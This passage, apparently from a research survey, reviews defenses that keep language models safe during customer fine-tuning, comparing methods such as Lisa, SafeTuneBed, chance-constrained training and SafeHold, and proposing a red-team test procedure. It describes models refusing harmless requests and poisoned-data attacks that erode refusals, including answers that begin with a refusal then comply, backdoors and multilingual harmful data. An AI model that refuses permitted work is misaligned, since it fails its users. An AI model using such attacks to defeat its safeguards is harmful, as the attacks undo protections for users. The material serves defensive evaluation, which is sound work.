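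*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) found a similar split among three alignment-stage defenses. All three refused every harmful test prompt before customer fine-tuning. After training on poisoned data, Booster by itself refused 50% of the prompts, while a combination of Vaccine and Booster refused 20% but scored better on OpenAI's moderation model. A provider therefore has to decide whether it wants refusals or harmless answers, and test the model after customer training.

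In the Vishnubhotla experiments, harmfulness usually rose in the first two epochs and then fell as accuracy kept improving, so stopping early could select an unsafe model. The cause of this rise and fall is unknown. The researchers also fixed the learning rate at 0.0002, ten times Kim and colleagues' default, so their search for capable models did not vary the setting most likely to affect safety.

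### SafeTuneBed

Differences like these make it hard to compare published results. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 defenses for their toolkit *SafeTuneBed* and found that over 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defense used.

The toolkit gives researchers shared versions of seven customer tasks: sentence labeling, news sorting, math, dialogue summaries, database queries, and the instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. Each task comes in a clean version and in versions with 5% and 30% harmful data from BeaverTails. A researcher adds a defense as a module with a training function, and a configuration file records the model, data, training settings and tests. The same code runs every defense and scores it on two sets of harmful requests and two tests of general ability.

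In a demonstration with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ranking of the defenses depended on how much of the training data was harmful. On clean data, Lisa was the least safe of three methods, with an ASR of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for ordinary LoRA and Vaccine. At 30% harmful data, Lisa was the safest. Its ASR after training on Alpaca was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for each of the others. A provider whose customers mostly upload harmless files would choose differently from one that expects attacks.

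SafeTuneBed doesn't make the defenses equally strong, though. Its demonstration used only MMLU and MT-Bench and did not measure accuracy on the customer's task, so a constraint that blocked all learning would score well on both benchmarks.

### Limiting how often refusals get worse

Even a well-measured average can hide serious failures. Suppose a provider tracks the loss on 100 refusals, and the average rises by 0.15. If every loss rose by that amount, each refusal would be about 14% less likely, which hardly matters. But the average would also rise by 0.15 if 95 losses stayed the same and five rose by 3, making those five refusals 20 times less likely.

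Chance-constrained training limits the number of such failures instead. Write $\Delta_i$ for the rise in loss on safe answer $i$ since the customer's job began. Entesari and Fazlyab require that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the safe answers may get worse by more than 0.1.

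A count has no useful gradient, because it stays flat and then jumps. The method therefore replaces it with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(1 + \beta(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\right) \le \alpha.$$

If the ramp's average is within the limit, the true fraction is too. Before each training step, the software estimates whether the customer's gradient would break the limit. If so, it changes the gradient by the smallest amount that would prevent this to first order. SPARD makes a similar correction after the step.

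The ramp gives rare failures less emphasis than the name suggests. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 10, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the ramp simplifies to $10\max(\Delta_i, 0)$. The constraint then requires the average rise, counting improvements as zero, to stay below 0.005. This is again a limit on an average, though a very strict one. It does guarantee the 5% limit, because if more than 5% of the answers got worse by over 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005. But every answer that gets worse has equal weight in the correction, no matter how much worse it gets. An exponential function, which Entesari and Fazlyab also discuss, would give the worst cases more weight.

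The guarantee also requires exact measurements, but the software estimates the constraint from only ten safe answers per step. This may be why changing $\alpha$ has so little effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.2 should allow 20 times as many violations, yet on SST2 the harmful score stayed between 30.0 and 32.0.

### Results of chance-constrained training

Entesari and Fazlyab compared their method with seven defenses on three models and three tasks, using files that were 50% harmful and three random seeds. They counted unsafe answers to 700 harmful requests from BeaverTails. In all nine combinations of model and task, the average harmful score after chance-constrained training was within about one point of the aligned model's.

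That starting point was poor in two of the three cases. The researchers had first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, which raised the harmful score from 43.4 to 54.6 on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3 to 78.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, the method therefore preserved a model that gave unsafe answers to nearly four-fifths of the requests. Starting from an Antibody-aligned version of Llama, with a score of 42.6, worked better. After math training, the score was 54.3 with the chance constraint and 72.1 with Antibody's own customer stage.

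On sentence labeling and news sorting, Safe LoRA and AsFT did about as well as the chance constraint. On math, those two learned little or nothing, while the chance constraint raised accuracy above the aligned model's on all three models and added almost no harm. SafeGrad learned more than the chance constraint but was less safe. With 5% harmful data, its harmful score was only 2.9 points higher than the chance constraint's and its math accuracy was 22.8 points higher, so many providers would prefer SafeGrad in that case.

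Entesari and Fazlyab also reported high percentiles of the judge's scores to look for rare failures. On SST2, the 99th percentile was 0.947 for their method and 0.992 for ordinary training. These scores measure how confident the judge is that an answer is unsafe. A mild insult can score higher than working instructions for a weapon, so a provider that cares about severity needs a judge that grades it. The method roughly doubled the time per training step.

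### Code generation

Harmful examples are especially hard to filter out of programming data. A script that scans a network for open ports is useful to both administrators and intruders, and a security company may need a model that can write one. Tian and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects a model's responses to requests for malicious code.

They found that the harmful data need not concern code. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three sets of 300 harmful examples, two about cybersecurity and one about general subjects. The general set did the most damage on all three tests of malicious code, with attack success rates between 91.6% and 98.5%. A provider that screened a coding customer's file only for malware would miss the general set.

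They also found that a refusal at the start of an answer often did not last. After training on one of the cybersecurity sets, the model went on to give harmful content for 22 of the 32 test requests where its probability of beginning with a refusal was above 0.9.

SafeHold, the method Tian and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the customer's loss, both computed on eight fixed harmful requests. One is a KL penalty on the first token of the answer, and the other is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a complete refusal. They trained five models on the 300 general harmful examples for 600 steps. These are averages over the five models, with ASR also averaged over the three code tests:

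| Method | ASR | Harmless requests refused (%) | Programming problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 52.0 | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary training | 95.1 | 59.0 | 38.2 |
| Lisa | 47.4 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.8 | 5.5 | 33.4 |
| SafeHold | 23.1 | 2.7 | 48.4 |

Training on the whole refusal mattered. When Tian and colleagues kept the KL penalty but trained only on the refusal's first token, the ASR was 61.7. SBR, which also protects the first token, had an ASR of 73.1. Both results support the earlier concern about protecting only the start of an answer.

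SafeHold made the models much safer than they were at the start, so it adds safety training as well as preserving what was already there. It is unclear how much it would hinder a legitimate customer's fine-tuning, because the training file contained only harmful examples and no useful task to learn. The improvement in programming must therefore have some other cause. The 59% in the table is also odd, since it would mean that models which complied with 95% of malicious requests refused most harmless ones. Mixing legitimate security work with malware and measuring both would answer the harder question about code.

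A broken model can pass a safety test. Mistral-7B fine-tuned with Lisa solved none of the 164 programming problems and repeated the same word over and over. Its attack success rate on one of the code tests was 35.4, close to SafeHold's 32.3, because the researchers counted unusable answers as failed attacks.

### How many test requests are enough

Suppose a provider sends 500 harmful requests to a finished model and the judge marks 10 answers unsafe. The measured rate is 2%, but a different 500 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

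$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.02$, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

If a second method produces 15 unsafe answers, its rate is 3% and its interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%. Two equally safe methods would differ by at least one percentage point in roughly three out of ten such comparisons, so the difference may be noise. A provider would need about 3,800 requests for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 2% and 3%.

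Sending the same requests to both models helps because the provider can compare them on only the requests where their results differ. But even if the second model failed on the same ten requests as the first and on five more, chance alone would still make all five differences favor the same model one time in 16.

Finding no unsafe answers in 500 test requests is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Rates for individual categories of harm are less certain because each is measured on fewer requests. If the 500 requests cover ten kinds of harm equally, each kind gets only 50. Ten unsafe answers would be a rate of 2% overall, but all ten could fall in one category, where the rate would be 20%.

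These intervals account only for the choice of requests, but the result also changes with the random seed used in training. In the math test with 50% harmful data, the chance constraint's accuracy averaged 26.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. A 95% interval for an average of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, here from almost zero to 54%, so the apparent advantage over Safe LoRA's 13.5% could be luck. With 5% harmful data, the two methods' standard deviations were only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so the gap of almost 25 points is convincing.

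### A test procedure

A provider can run a full set of tests once for each combination of base model and constraint, then a shorter set on every customer's finished model. It should set limits for the harmful score and loss of accuracy in advance, and compare each result with the original aligned model and with a model fine-tuned without the constraint. Published evaluations usually include harmless data or several proportions of harmful data, and some include long training runs. They usually omit unseen kinds of harm, needless refusals and customers who know the defense.

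1. **Harmless data.** Train on several real tasks, including long, helpful answers like those in Alpaca and very short answers like those in ARC. Measure task accuracy, harmful answers and coherence.

2. **Several poison ratios.** Use files with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 100% harmful data, with at least three seeds each. Rankings can reverse between clean and poisoned files, as Lisa's did in SafeTuneBed. The fully harmful file matters most for methods that reweight examples, such as Antibody.

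3. **Long runs.** Train for the largest number of steps and at the highest learning rate that the service allows, and test at intervals. A method that slows the damage can look as good as one that stops it if the job is short.

4. **Unseen kinds of harm.** Leave whole categories, such as fraud, out of the alignment data and then test on them. Different requests from the same collection are an easier test. Goel and colleagues went partway by training on harmful examples from one collection and testing on four others as well, but those collections cover many of the same subjects.

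5. **Needless refusals.** Send harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. XSTest has 250 prompts of this kind. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only its 200 unsafe prompts, and the standard SafeTuneBed tests do not include it. The provider should add requests from its customers' own fields, since a medical or security company will ask about subjects that a general test barely covers.

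6. **Customers who know the defense.** Give testers a description of the constraint and let them submit any file a customer could. Against methods that protect the first tokens, they should try answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. If a classifier sets the strength, they can use the "obedient agent" examples. They should also try backdoors, several jobs in a row on the same model, and harmful text in other languages. *TamperBench* includes French versions of its attacks. In a hosted service, the testers should search over the files and settings that customers control, and the provider should report the worst result they find.
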